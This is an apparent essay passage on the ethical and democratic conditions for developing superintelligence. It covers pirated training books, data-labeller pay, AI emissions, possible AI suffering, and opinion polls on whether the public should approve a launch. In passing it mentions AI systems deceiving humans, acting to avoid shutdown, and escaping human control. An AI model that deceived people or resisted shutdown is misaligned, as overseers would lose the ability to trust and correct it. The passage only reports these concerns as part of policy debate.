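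The most hopeful reply, as Nielsen recognises, is that society would defend itself in other ways. Governments could control the equipment for making viruses, laboratories could screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences, and aligned systems could help design defences. He also notes that someone in 5000 BCE would have expected disaster if told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, yet laws and institutions improved. But laws and institutions had thousands of years to improve. A safety case for superintelligence would therefore have to cover both the system and the world into which developers release it, including who could copy the system, who could remove its safeguards, and whether the defences would be ready in time.

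## Keeping to ethical limits during development

A superintelligence could turn out safe and hugely beneficial even if its developers had stolen, exploited or polluted to build it. Under the conditional case, developers must also use morally permissible means, and success does not excuse wrongs they commit along the way. Almost everyone agrees with this in general, but they can mean very different things by it.

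### Three ways to read the condition

The strictest reading of ethical limits is about rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described rights as side constraints, moral limits on means that good results do not by themselves override. Someone who treats property rights as a side constraint may not steal even to prevent two other thefts, while someone whose goal is to reduce theft might. *The Ethics of Building What We Cannot Control*, a forum essay about superintelligence, defends a similar limit using Immanuel Kant's rule that we must never treat people merely as a means. It also warns that imagining a wonderful and inevitable future makes it easier to dismiss harm in the present.

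On the compensation reading, developers may harm people as long as they compensate everyone they harm. On the proportionality reading, they may cause harm if it is small enough compared with the gain, whether or not those harmed are compensated.

Suppose researchers take blood from a sleeping patient without asking. The patient wakes up with a sore arm, and the blood leads to a cure for a fatal disease. The three readings give different answers about this case and two variations on it:

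| What the researchers do | Rights | Compensation | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the blood secretly and pay nothing | Wrong | Wrong | Acceptable |
| Take the blood secretly and pay well afterwards | Wrong | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Ask first and pay well, for a study that is useless | Acceptable | Acceptable | Wrong |

The hoped-for gains from superintelligence are large enough to make almost any harm look proportionate. If superintelligence were worth $100 trillion, $1 trillion of damage would be only 1% of the gain. But the fair comparison is between a harm and the benefit that depends on it. If the researchers could have woken the patient and asked, taking the blood secretly only saved them a few minutes, since they could have had the cure anyway. Under this stricter test, developers have to show that they couldn't get the benefit without the harm.

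The rights reading has the opposite problem, because it permits a lot of serious harm. A new bakery can ruin the one across the street without violating anybody's rights. The rights reading is also hard to accept when the stakes are extreme, and Nozick left open whether rights could give way to prevent a catastrophe. Compensation can't help people who have died, and it lets rich companies buy permission for things they shouldn't do. The most sensible condition is probably that developers respect basic rights, compensate people for other serious harms, and don't cause harm they could easily avoid.

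### Pirated books

The best-documented wrong in AI development is the use of pirated books. Thubron's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* reports that, according to court documents, Anthropic built a library of more than seven million pirated books while developing Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, an exception to US copyright law, but that downloading and keeping pirated copies was not. In July 2026 another judge gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement (*Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

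On the rights reading, paying later doesn't make the piracy acceptable, because the authors never had a chance to refuse. Whether the training was also wrong depends on what rights authors have. The judge ruled only on US law, so someone could still think authors have a moral right to keep their work out of a machine that may compete with them.

The settlement does better as compensation. It pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to Scripps News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over books used to train Claude*. That is about a hundred times the price of a $30 book, although authors have to share it with publishers and lawyers. The number of books covered is only about 7% of the number in the pirate library, and about 350 authors opted out, some hoping to win more in court. The settlement also pays nothing for income writers might lose to AI, because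 the judge had found the training itself lawful.

Even if Claude's benefits justify training on books, the piracy fails the stricter version of proportionality, because Anthropic didn't need it. The company also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them, which Alsup allowed. At $30 each, seven million books would have cost about $210 million, or a seventh of the settlement.

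### The people who label the data

AI developers depend on people who label images, rate a model's answers and filter out violent material. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for Germany's development agency, GIZ, describes this work in Africa and Asia. Some workers earn $1.50 to $2 an hour. In Kenya, some employers have set contracts to expire just before workers would qualify for regular benefits. Content moderators watch footage of killings and child abuse, and many develop depression, insomnia or post-traumatic stress. Non-disclosure agreements can prevent them from discussing their work even with their families or a therapist.

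Conditions in the United States are better but still poor. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 American data workers in 2025. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, and a quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. About a quarter spent more than eight hours a week waiting for tasks, and most got no pay for waiting. Eight unpaid hours would reduce the median worker's effective wage to less than $12 an hour. A union and a campaign group ran the survey and recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so it may overrepresent unhappy workers. Even so, many respondents liked the flexible hours and wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved.

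Defenders can say that people choose these jobs because their other options are worse. That is a reasonable reply to complaints about low pay, at least on the rights reading, which allows people to accept a bad deal, but it is much weaker when employers hide what the work involves or punish workers who complain. In Kenya, 43 moderators sued Meta, alleging that they had lost their jobs and been blacklisted for trying to form a union. SOMO, a Dutch research centre that studies multinational companies, cites a report that workers in the Philippines earned less than the legal minimum wage while labelling data for Google's self-driving car division.

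Treating these workers better would cost the industry very little. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites an estimate that the whole data labelling market was worth $1.2 billion in 2024. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend $745 billion on data centres in 2026, according to Heatmap News' *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026). Doubling the industry's spending on labelling would have added less than 0.2% to that bill, or less than 2% if the labelling market is really ten times larger. The worst conditions fail all three readings because they violate rights, leave workers to pay for their own therapy, and aren't necessary.

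Governments have started to respond. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted a treaty on platform work by 406 votes to 8. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), the treaty covers data labelling and content moderation, and protects safe working conditions and collective bargaining even for workers who are not legally employees. Countries still have to ratify it and put it into their own laws.

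### Electricity, layoffs and military use

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. The International Energy Agency projects that they will use 1,000 a year by 2030, with AI responsible for about three quarters of the increase. Jalopnik's *Analysis Shows All Those Data Centers Under Construction* reports a Financial Times estimate that the 60 largest data centres that leading US technology companies are building will emit 101.5 million tons of carbon dioxide a year.

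The rights reading doesn't give a clear answer here, because almost everyone emits carbon and a strict ban would also rule out driving to work. Compensation is more useful. In DICE, a standard model of the climate and the economy, each ton emitted in 2025 does about $84 of damage if climate policy stays weak. At that rate, the 60 data centres would do about $8.5 billion of damage a year, about 1% of what the four companies expected to spend in 2026. The companies could afford to pay for the damage, but there is no system for getting the money to the people harmed, many of whom haven't been born yet.

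Layoffs are almost the reverse of the pirated books. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The true effect could be smaller, because AI is a convenient excuse for cuts that a company wanted to make anyway, or larger, because the count leaves out people whom companies never hired. Most layoffs violate no rights, since few people have a right to keep a job forever, and large gains in productivity might outweigh the harm. But workers who get no help have lost their income for other people's benefit, so the compensation reading condemns what the other two may allow. (How to share the gains is a separate condition.)

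Military use is the hardest case for compensation, because nobody can compensate the dead. The law of war combines the other two readings. Armies may never deliberately attack civilians, which is a side constraint, and accidental harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, which is a test of proportionality. AI companies have also set their own limits, but these can be fragile. If a company gives up a limit when competition increases, it was never treating that limit as a side constraint. In 2018 Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. It dropped the promise in February 2025, citing global competition over AI.

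Surveillance can also happen while companies are developing ordinary products. In February 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that Meta's smart glasses had captured intimate recordings and that the company disclosed little about how it stored or used them. Workers at Sama, an outsourcing firm in Nairobi, had helped train the AI in those glasses. Arends reports that Meta then ended its contract with Sama, which laid off more than 1,000 people, and that several workers blamed the story. One of them had been earning about $230 a month. If the workers are right, Meta's response to the privacy report mostly hurt the people with the least power over it.

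### Polluting now in the hope of a cure

Some supporters of AI think its effect on the climate will eventually pay for itself. In 2024 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said the world would miss its climate goals anyway. ITPro quotes him as saying, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". His argument, with the missing steps filled in, is roughly this:

1. The world will miss its climate goals whatever AI companies do.
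2. Superintelligence could solve climate change.
3. It would arrive soon enough to help.
4. Limiting emissions from AI would seriously delay it.
5. The harm in the meantime is worth accepting.

Therefore governments should let AI worsen climate change for now.

Schmidt may well be right that the world will miss its climate goals, but missing them makes each extra ton of emissions more harmful, which is a reason to care more about new emissions. In DICE, damage grows with the square of the temperature increase, so an extra tenth of a degree does about 50% more damage at 3°C of warming than at 2°C (3.1² − 3² = 0.61, while 2.1² − 2² = 0.41).

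Superintelligence might help by making clean energy very cheap, but nobody knows whether it could, and companies' claims about the climate benefits of existing AI are often poorly supported. *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026) found that only 26% of such claims cited published academic research and 36% cited no evidence. The report is campaign material and examines today's AI, not superintelligence, but it also found that most of the claimed benefits came from older, narrower kinds of AI. If those benefits are real, they are a reason to build tool AI, which needs much less energy than the race to superintelligence.

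In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) added AI to DICE to test the trade-off. In their model, AI increases emissions by using electricity and making the economy grow, but it also makes industry more efficient and helps people adapt to a warmer climate. They compared a future in which AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did with one in which it starts a new industrial revolution.

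| | Like earlier information technology | Like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth per person in 2100 (1.8% without AI) | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Extra warming by 2100 under weak climate policy | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Share of AI's gains lost to climate costs under weak policy | About a fifth | About a quarter |
| Share lost with the best carbon tax | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| Best AI investment in 2100 under weak policy | 3.3% of output | 5.1% of output |
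| Best AI investment in 2100 with warming below 2°C | 3.7% of output | 12.7% of output |

Even with weak climate policy, the gains from AI are several times larger than the climate costs, so these results don't support giving up AI to protect the climate. But they undermine Schmidt's choice between betting on AI and constraining it, because a carbon tax would preserve nearly all of the gains. Climate policy also makes it worth investing more in AI, because an economy with less climate damage benefits more from AI.

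Schmidt could answer that neither future includes a superintelligence that invents, say, very cheap carbon removal. That is true, but his argument then depends on an invention that nobody can describe yet. The model also adds up gains and losses as if they belonged to one household, but a farmer whose land dries out may get nothing from the growth.

The argument about timing is stronger than critics usually admit. Suppose coal supplied all 1,000 terawatt-hours that data centres may use in 2030, which would emit about a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Ten years of that would warm the world by less than 0.005°C, using the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's central estimate of 0.45°C per trillion tonnes. If superintelligence arrives within a decade and solves the problem, the extra warming will be tiny. This makes it hard to agree with *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, which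 suggests that the attempt could itself cause human extinction through climate change. The serious warming in the model by Ye and colleagues comes from decades of growth without good climate policy. Schmidt's bet would therefore do much more harm if it didn't succeed quickly, so it makes sense to have a carbon tax in place in case he is wrong.

Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, points out that Schmidt has a large financial stake in AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Schmidt has since also backed Bolt, a company that aims to supply data centres with land, water and energy. These interests are a reason to be careful about relying on Schmidt's judgement of how much harm other people should accept, though they don't make his argument wrong.

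Nordhaus (2026) makes a different case in *Could AI Save the Planet?*, arguing that data centres could help clean up the electricity grid without superintelligence. In the full essay, published in the Hindustan Times as *Protect the Earth—Build More Data Centers*, he explains that they need reliable power around the clock and can pay high prices for it, which makes them good first customers for new nuclear and geothermal plants. This is plausible, but between 2024 and 2025 emissions still rose by 16% at Amazon, 18% at Alphabet (Google's parent company) and 25% at Microsoft. Governments could require the clean power that Nordhaus expects instead of waiting for it.

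### Possible wrongs to AI systems

Developers might also wrong the systems they build. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, as people can wrong a dog but not a chair. On the most common view, being a moral patient depends on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Some philosophers think having goals of one's own could be enough. Nobody has a reliable test for sentience in AI. A chatbot's descriptions of its feelings are weak evidence, because it learned to write from text by people who have feelings.

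*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) raises the possibility that developers could create systems in a continuous state of mental suffering. Because software is easy to copy, there could be an enormous number of such systems. If Amodei's fast-thinking copies also experienced time 10 times faster than people do, a million of them could go through 10 million years of suffering in one year. Even with only a 1% chance that such systems can suffer, the expected amount would be 100,000 years of suffering each year.

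There are several proposals for avoiding this. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 report by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, more modestly asked companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of sentience and prepare policies. In August 2025 Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations.

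Precautions that take this little effort are worth taking even if sentience is unlikely. Britain already gives lobsters and octopuses some legal protection despite uncertainty about what they feel. Metzinger's ban is much harder to fit into the conditional case. If nobody can tell whether a system is conscious, then building any superintelligence might count as knowingly risking consciousness, and the ethical condition could block the project for decades. Being too generous is also risky, because a company that treated a system as a person might hesitate to switch it off when it became dangerous.

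Van Belle considers the ethical question urgent but argues that well-meaning developers shouldn't hold back too much, because others with worse aims will continue anyway. This argument is weak when applied to AI suffering, because a developer's good intentions alone don't make a system suffer less during training. The argument works only if well-meaning developers would treat their systems better, which means accepting some of the restraint that Van Belle wants to limit.

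### What scruples might cost

Ethical limits may also lead to more deaths by delaying superintelligence. If superintelligence could prevent a third of the world's 170,000 daily deaths, each month of delay would result in about 1.7 million preventable deaths, which seems far worse than copying some books without permission. Someone who holds the rights reading can reply that failing to save people is different from wronging them. For example, a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with the organs. But that comparison is less convincing when the wrong is minor and millions of lives are at stake.

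Most ethical limits cost money rather than time. Companies can buy the books they train on, pay data workers properly and pay for their carbon emissions without stopping work. Even a limit that takes time will not delay the launch if something else is holding it up for longer. If safety research needs five more years, a company can spend an extra year licensing its data and still be ready in time. The objection that ethical limits cause delay has real force only against limits that would delay a safe launch, such as a long ban on systems that might be conscious.

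Another worry is that scrupulous developers will lose to unscrupulous ones. *The Ethics of Building What We Cannot Control* replies that "strategic pressure does not confer moral permission". That is right if the limits are what Nozick calls side constraints, which forbid violating rights even to prevent worse violations by others. Someone who cares mainly about results should instead ask whether breaking the rule would change who wins, and whether the winner would still be the more ethical developer afterwards. On the first question, buying seven million books for $210 million would hardly have decided the race.

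Van Belle compares the situation to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The comparison is also a warning that people who accept a wrong because of a race may not stop when the race is over. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on building a bomb. Almost everyone else stayed, and the Trinity test took place two months after Germany surrendered.

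### AI ethics and AI safety

Some critics think that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI already causes. The dispute is partly between AI ethics researchers, who mostly study present problems such as bias, privacy, copyright and energy use, and AI safety researchers, who mostly study the risk that advanced systems will escape human control. Aaronson joked in 2022 that the two groups despise each other like the rival Judean liberation fronts in a Monty Python film.

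In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) reports that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from people in AI ethics, although he had expected the two sides to complain about each other equally. He says he works mostly on safety, so his account may not be neutral.

The complaint assumes that safety and ethics compete for a fixed amount of attention. But worry about extinction could also make people more interested in AI's effects generally. If one extra unit of attention to safety increases total attention to both fields by *m* units, attention to ethics changes by *m* − 1, which is a gain only if *m* is above 1.

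Häggström cites two early studies that suggest AI ethics gains from attention to AI safety. Erich Grunewald found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially during the rest of 2023, after warnings about extinction received heavy press coverage that spring. The release of GPT-4 at about the same time could explain much of the rise. Daniel Friedrich avoided this problem by running an experiment, in which people who had first read about AI safety concerns were more supportive of tackling problems in AI ethics. Neither study is conclusive, but critics who are certain that safety crowds out ethics have little evidence for it.

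Häggström thinks the more important question is whether the extinction risk is real. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, has called it a ghost story, and if she is right, money spent on reducing it is wasted. Häggström suggests psychological reasons why AI ethicists dismiss the risk, such as a habit of joking about *Terminator* films. He admits this is speculation, and it does little to settle the question, since safety researchers also have habits and loyalties that might mislead them.

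Émile Torres, a critic of both AI safety and the AI industry, argues that many safety advocates will join the race to superintelligence as soon as they think someone has solved alignment. Häggström treats this mainly as an unfair attack, but it describes the conditional case fairly accurately, except that alignment is only one of the conditions. Torres rejects superintelligence itself as a Western, colonial project, so solving alignment would not end the disagreement.

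The two fields often need the same things. Alexander argued in 2022 that people who want less racist AI and people who fear murderous AI should be allies, because both need companies to be able to control their systems. Both fields also have reason to care how data workers are treated, because some of these workers test models for dangerous or false answers, and treating them badly makes the safety tests worse. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. More than half of those with a time limit for each task said it was often too short to do the work accurately.

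## Who would have to agree

The conditional case requires developers to include the people a superintelligence would affect. A company that bought every book it trained on, paid its data workers well and covered its carbon costs would still fall short if it launched one without asking anyone outside the boardroom. Including people can mean giving them a say in the decision or a share of the results. A company could send everyone on Earth an equal part of its profits without giving them a say, and a world referendum could approve a launch that made only shareholders rich. A say matters even to people who expect to gain, because the launch would risk their lives whether or not they had agreed to it.

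### Why medical consent doesn't scale

Before an operation, a doctor must explain the procedure, its risks and the alternatives. The patient must understand this and decide freely, and may refuse for any reason. Häggström finds it plausible at first glance that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would need the same kind of consent before risking other people's lives. But the rule is hard to apply to a project that affects everybody. The closest comparison Häggström finds is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate.

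The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson described the problem in 2006. If every person can veto a project, almost no large project will go ahead. Even if only one person in a billion would refuse to allow superintelligence, the expected number of refusals among 8 billion people is 8, and the chance that nobody refuses is e^(−8), or about 1 in 3,000. The same rule would have blocked railways and power stations. But without a veto, some people will face the risks against their will. Hansson thinks it is wrong to call that informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

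Patients can have a veto over heart surgery because each operation is on one person, and refusing it doesn't stop anyone else from having one. Bostrom's comparison between superintelligence and heart surgery fails on this point, because building superintelligence would affect all 8 billion people at once.

### A majority of the world

Häggström's alternative is democratic consent. In 2025 he asked for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it, and said that neither condition was met. In *Full speed ahead!* he makes a much bigger demand, the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population". The United States has about 4% of the world's people, and it and China together have about a fifth, so even unanimous support in both countries would be far short of a world majority.

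People who lost such a vote would still face a risk they had rejected, so Hansson's objection still applies to them. But they would have had an equal vote and a chance to persuade the others, which is a lot more than people have now. The losing side in a democracy gets no more than that on war or taxes.

The campaign for the *Statement on Superintelligence* also has difficulty showing that it speaks for people outside the United States. "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," Aguirre says in the launch release that Hardin reposted. He adds that his organisation did ask, but its survey covered 2,000 adults, all in the United States.

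The rest of the world may not be more cautious than Americans. In September 2026 Politico commissioned a poll in the United States, Canada and four European countries. About half of the adults in each country wanted to pause AI development, from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. But all six countries are rich. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. People can like AI and still oppose superintelligence, so this doesn't show how a world vote would go, but campaigners can't assume the world would vote with them. People with less income and worse medical care may have good reasons to accept more risk.

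Many people also have no effective say. Billions live under governments they can't vote out. Europeans can vote, but the European Union has almost no companies building the most advanced models apart from Mistral in France, so a European decision against building superintelligence would stop very little of the work.

Almost 30% of the world's people are under 18. They have the most years to lose in a catastrophe and would live longest with the results of a success. Some reformers have proposed giving parents extra votes to cast for their children, which would help if parents voted as their children would want. Waiting would also help, because more than 120 million people reach adulthood each year. But a long wait would exclude everyone who dies before the vote.

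Nobody can ask people who don't exist yet whether they agree. Wales has a commissioner who advises the government on behalf of future generations but can't block its decisions. Avoiding choices that later people couldn't reverse would protect them more, and this favours waiting over launching a superintelligent AI.

### Elections, referendums, assemblies and treaties

No existing institution could ask the whole world. These are the main candidates for asking part of it:

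| Procedure | Who takes part | What they are likely to know | Whether they can change course |
|---|---|---|---|
| National election | Adult citizens of one country | Little about AI, unless it dominates the campaign | At the next election |
| Referendum | Adult citizens of one country | More, because there is only one question | In another referendum |
| Citizens' assembly | Perhaps 100 people, chosen by lottery | Most, after weeks with experts | Usually, because it only gives advice |
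| Treaty | Governments | Officials know a lot, citizens may not | A state can usually withdraw |

Häggström has elections in mind as the procedure, but an election settles many questions at once, and a candidate who wins because of food prices has no mandate to launch a superintelligence. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll of 1,502 registered US voters, commissioned for a group that campaigns on AI. Democrats and Republicans agreed that the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI, but AI came last on a list of 13 issues that voters cared about.

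AI companies can also spend money to influence the outcome. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reports that political groups with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic had spent more than $55 million on the 2026 US races. The spending may have backfired. In a poll that an advocacy group for strong AI regulation helped run, about three quarters of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate who took such money.

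Members of a parliament can raise the question themselves. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, written by the campaign group ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law because parliament gives them so little time.

A referendum lets people vote on one issue separately from others, and a citizens' assembly deals better with voters' lack of knowledge. Ireland used both on abortion: an assembly of 99 citizens heard evidence and recommended changing the law, and voters approved the change in 2018. A global assembly is also possible, since organisers recruited 100 people from around the world by lottery in 2021 to discuss climate change. But a random sample of 100 people has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so if the assembly split 55 to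 45, most of the world might still agree with the minority.

Only a treaty could bind several countries, and Americans are divided on international coordination. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that 51% of registered voters in a May 2026 poll wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries, while 49% wanted it to act independently. About 6 in 10 Democrats favoured coordination, and about 6 in 10 Republicans opposed it.

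Under all four procedures, people can reverse a decision to wait but not a launch. This makes repeated votes dangerous. Suppose a yearly referendum has a 10% chance of approving a launch each time, because opinion moves up and down. The chance of at least one approval in ten years is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, even though the public is against a launch in most years. If the rule required approval in two consecutive years, the chance would be only about 8%. Real opinion changes more slowly, so the rule would still help, but less. Sweden already uses a similar rule for changes to its constitution, which parliament must pass twice, with an election in between.

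### The Future of Life Institute's poll

The best-known evidence on public opinion comes from *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey by the polling firm Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute. The firm questioned 2,000 US adults online between September 29 and October 5, 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read that "superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks, and that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks.

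The percentages below combine the firm's results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The two approximate figures come from subtraction.

| View on superhuman AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | About 34% |
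| Ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | About 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |

The Institute adds the first two rows together for its headline figure of 64%, and describes the 5% as supporters of the status quo. Its president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That 95% includes people with no clear view, and people who would leave superintelligence to normal business, which many would call the status quo. A fairer comparison is 64% against 16%, which is still a large majority against the present course.

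For the conditional case, the split within the 64% matters more than the total. About 34% of Americans would allow superintelligence once it was safe, while 30% would never allow it. If everyone in the other four rows came to support a launch, about 66% would back it. So the poll shows very little buy-in today but doesn't rule it out in the future.

The poll also suggests that people who know more about AI are more cautious. Of those who scored highest on a test of what AI can already do, 72% were in the first two rows, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers. But some questions tested whether people knew that AI can deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. People who already feared AI would be more likely to get those right, so the test partly measures worry. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more open to development, though they may have been overconfident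 or worked in the industry.

### How the question changes the answer

Other polls agree that Americans want more caution, but they disagree widely about how much. Three polls from September 2026 asked about stopping or pausing AI:

| Poll | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, slow down, or one of two other answers | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
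| Politico | Pause because AI is already good enough, or continue for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Data for Progress | Support or oppose a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |

The Quinnipiac figures come from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Politico's US figures from Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), and the others from Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Data for Progress polled only likely voters, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 38 points. The simplest explanation is that when a poll offers slowing down as a middle option, many people who would otherwise support a pause choose it instead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

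The bill combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so the 68% who supported it may include people who wanted only the pause. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, which offered "never" as a separate answer, less than half that share chose it.

A policy can poll well because the alternative offered is unattractive. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development when the only other choice was rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 14%, but few serious people propose having no regulation at all.

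Mentioning a benefit in a poll question can increase support for giving AI power. The Heartland Institute's *41% of Young Voters Support Giving Artificial Intelligence Sweeping Government Powers* (2025) reports that 35% of likely voters aged 18 to 39 would let an AI control all of the world's largest militaries when told that the purpose would be to reduce deaths from war. Many of them probably had not thought this through.

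Mentioning a danger may also influence people. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich refused to take part in the 2023 survey of AI researchers because he thought its questions encouraged the idea that AI is an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The same complaint applies to polls that ask the public about extinction, but leaving that question out would hide the main reason people want a say.

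Wording also makes it hard to follow opinion over time. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* found that 49% of respondents in 2023 thought AI was developing too fast. In October 2026 the figure was 64%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But 19% were unsure in 2023 and almost nobody was in 2026, so among people who gave an opinion, the share rose only from about 60% to 65%.

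Pollsters rarely ask about superintelligence itself. In ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 60% of British adults wanted to prohibit AI that could become smarter than humans, and 73% wanted to halt its quick development. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a September 2026 Bryson Gillette poll of 1,000 registered US voters, in which 58% opposed companies building superintelligence. The 58% and 60% majorities are clear but not overwhelming, and a few years of good experience with AI could plausibly reverse them.

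### How strong is "strong"?

The *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for "strong public buy-in" but gives no number. A bare majority seems too little for a decision that nobody can reverse, especially when rewording the question can move the result by 38 points. Many constitutions require a two-thirds majority for important changes. By that standard, superintelligence would need the support of almost every American who doesn't currently say "never", since they make up roughly two thirds of the public.

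Buy-in should also be for a particular launch, just as a patient consents to a specific operation by a specific surgeon and not to surgery in general. If polls today show that people oppose superintelligence, buy-in is missing, and that is enough to rule out a launch under this condition. But support in today's polls wouldn't count as informed consent to a future launch, because no developer has yet described a finished system and given an estimate of its risk that independent scientists accept.

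A sensible test would require two-thirds support for a specific launch in two votes at least a year apart, after voters had heard the scientists' estimate of the risk. It should also require majorities in most regions of the world, so that a few large countries couldn't outvote everyone else. This is demanding, and any exact number is partly arbitrary, but a vague standard would let developers decide when they had enough support.

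Public buy-in also has to come from informing people, not only from marketing. In the debate that Mowshowitz collected, Daniel Kokotajlo recalled hearing at OpenAI, "We need to sell the public on AGI", because otherwise people would be angry and wouldn't let the company build it. A company can fairly argue for its product, but if it hides the risks, the public hasn't consented, just as an enthusiastic patient hasn't consented to an operation if the doctor hid its risks.

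The public may not want to decide alone. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, international scientific organisations were the most popular choice to determine whether and how anyone develops advanced AI, and technology companies came fourth. This fits a division of labour in which scientists estimate the risk and the public decides whether the benefits justify it.

### Did anyone vote on the printing press?

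One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology had ever met the Statement's two tests, and listed examples from fire to mobile phones. People often feared new inventions and got used to them later. The reader's argument implies that if earlier generations had waited for strong public support, they might have gone without many things that almost everyone is now glad to have.

People have sometimes voted on technology. In 1978 Austrians voted 50.5% to 49.5% against switching on a finished nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. Most inventions were never put to a vote, but the best argument for treating superintelligence differently is that it can't be tried in one town first, whereas a town that disliked electric light could go back to gas. Several leading AI developers also put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, which the makers of the telephone did not.

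The objection reveals a real problem with the condition. People usually come to accept a technology by using it, but they would have to decide whether to accept superintelligent AI before they could use it. Getting used to weaker systems would help only partly.

### Can voters judge this?

Voters might be wrong. In a poll by the Center for Data Innovation (2024), 40% of British adults said they hadn't known that leading AI companies were trying to build superintelligence. Many more people have probably heard about it since, but they may not understand it.

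The jury theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet shows how much small differences in voters' accuracy matter in a large group. Suppose 10,000 people vote independently on a question with a right answer. The majority will be right about 98% of the time if each person has a 51% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time if each has a 49% chance. Voters who all watch the same misleading advertisement aren't independent, so adding more of them doesn't make the majority more likely to be right.

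This is a good argument for citizens' assemblies and for leaving the risk estimate to scientists, but a weaker one for leaving the decision to AI companies. Their leaders have a stake in the launch, and 74% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in those leaders. Part of the decision also has no right answer for experts to know. A doctor who knows that an operation has a 5% chance of killing a patient still can't tell the patient how much to value ten more years of life.

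### The claim of the dying

Bostrom's calculations suggest an objection to any public veto. In answer to Yudkowsky and Soares, he writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". People who expect to die soon are always a small minority, so healthy people can outvote them. Many countries let dying patients try unproven drugs, and would not let the patients' neighbours vote on it.

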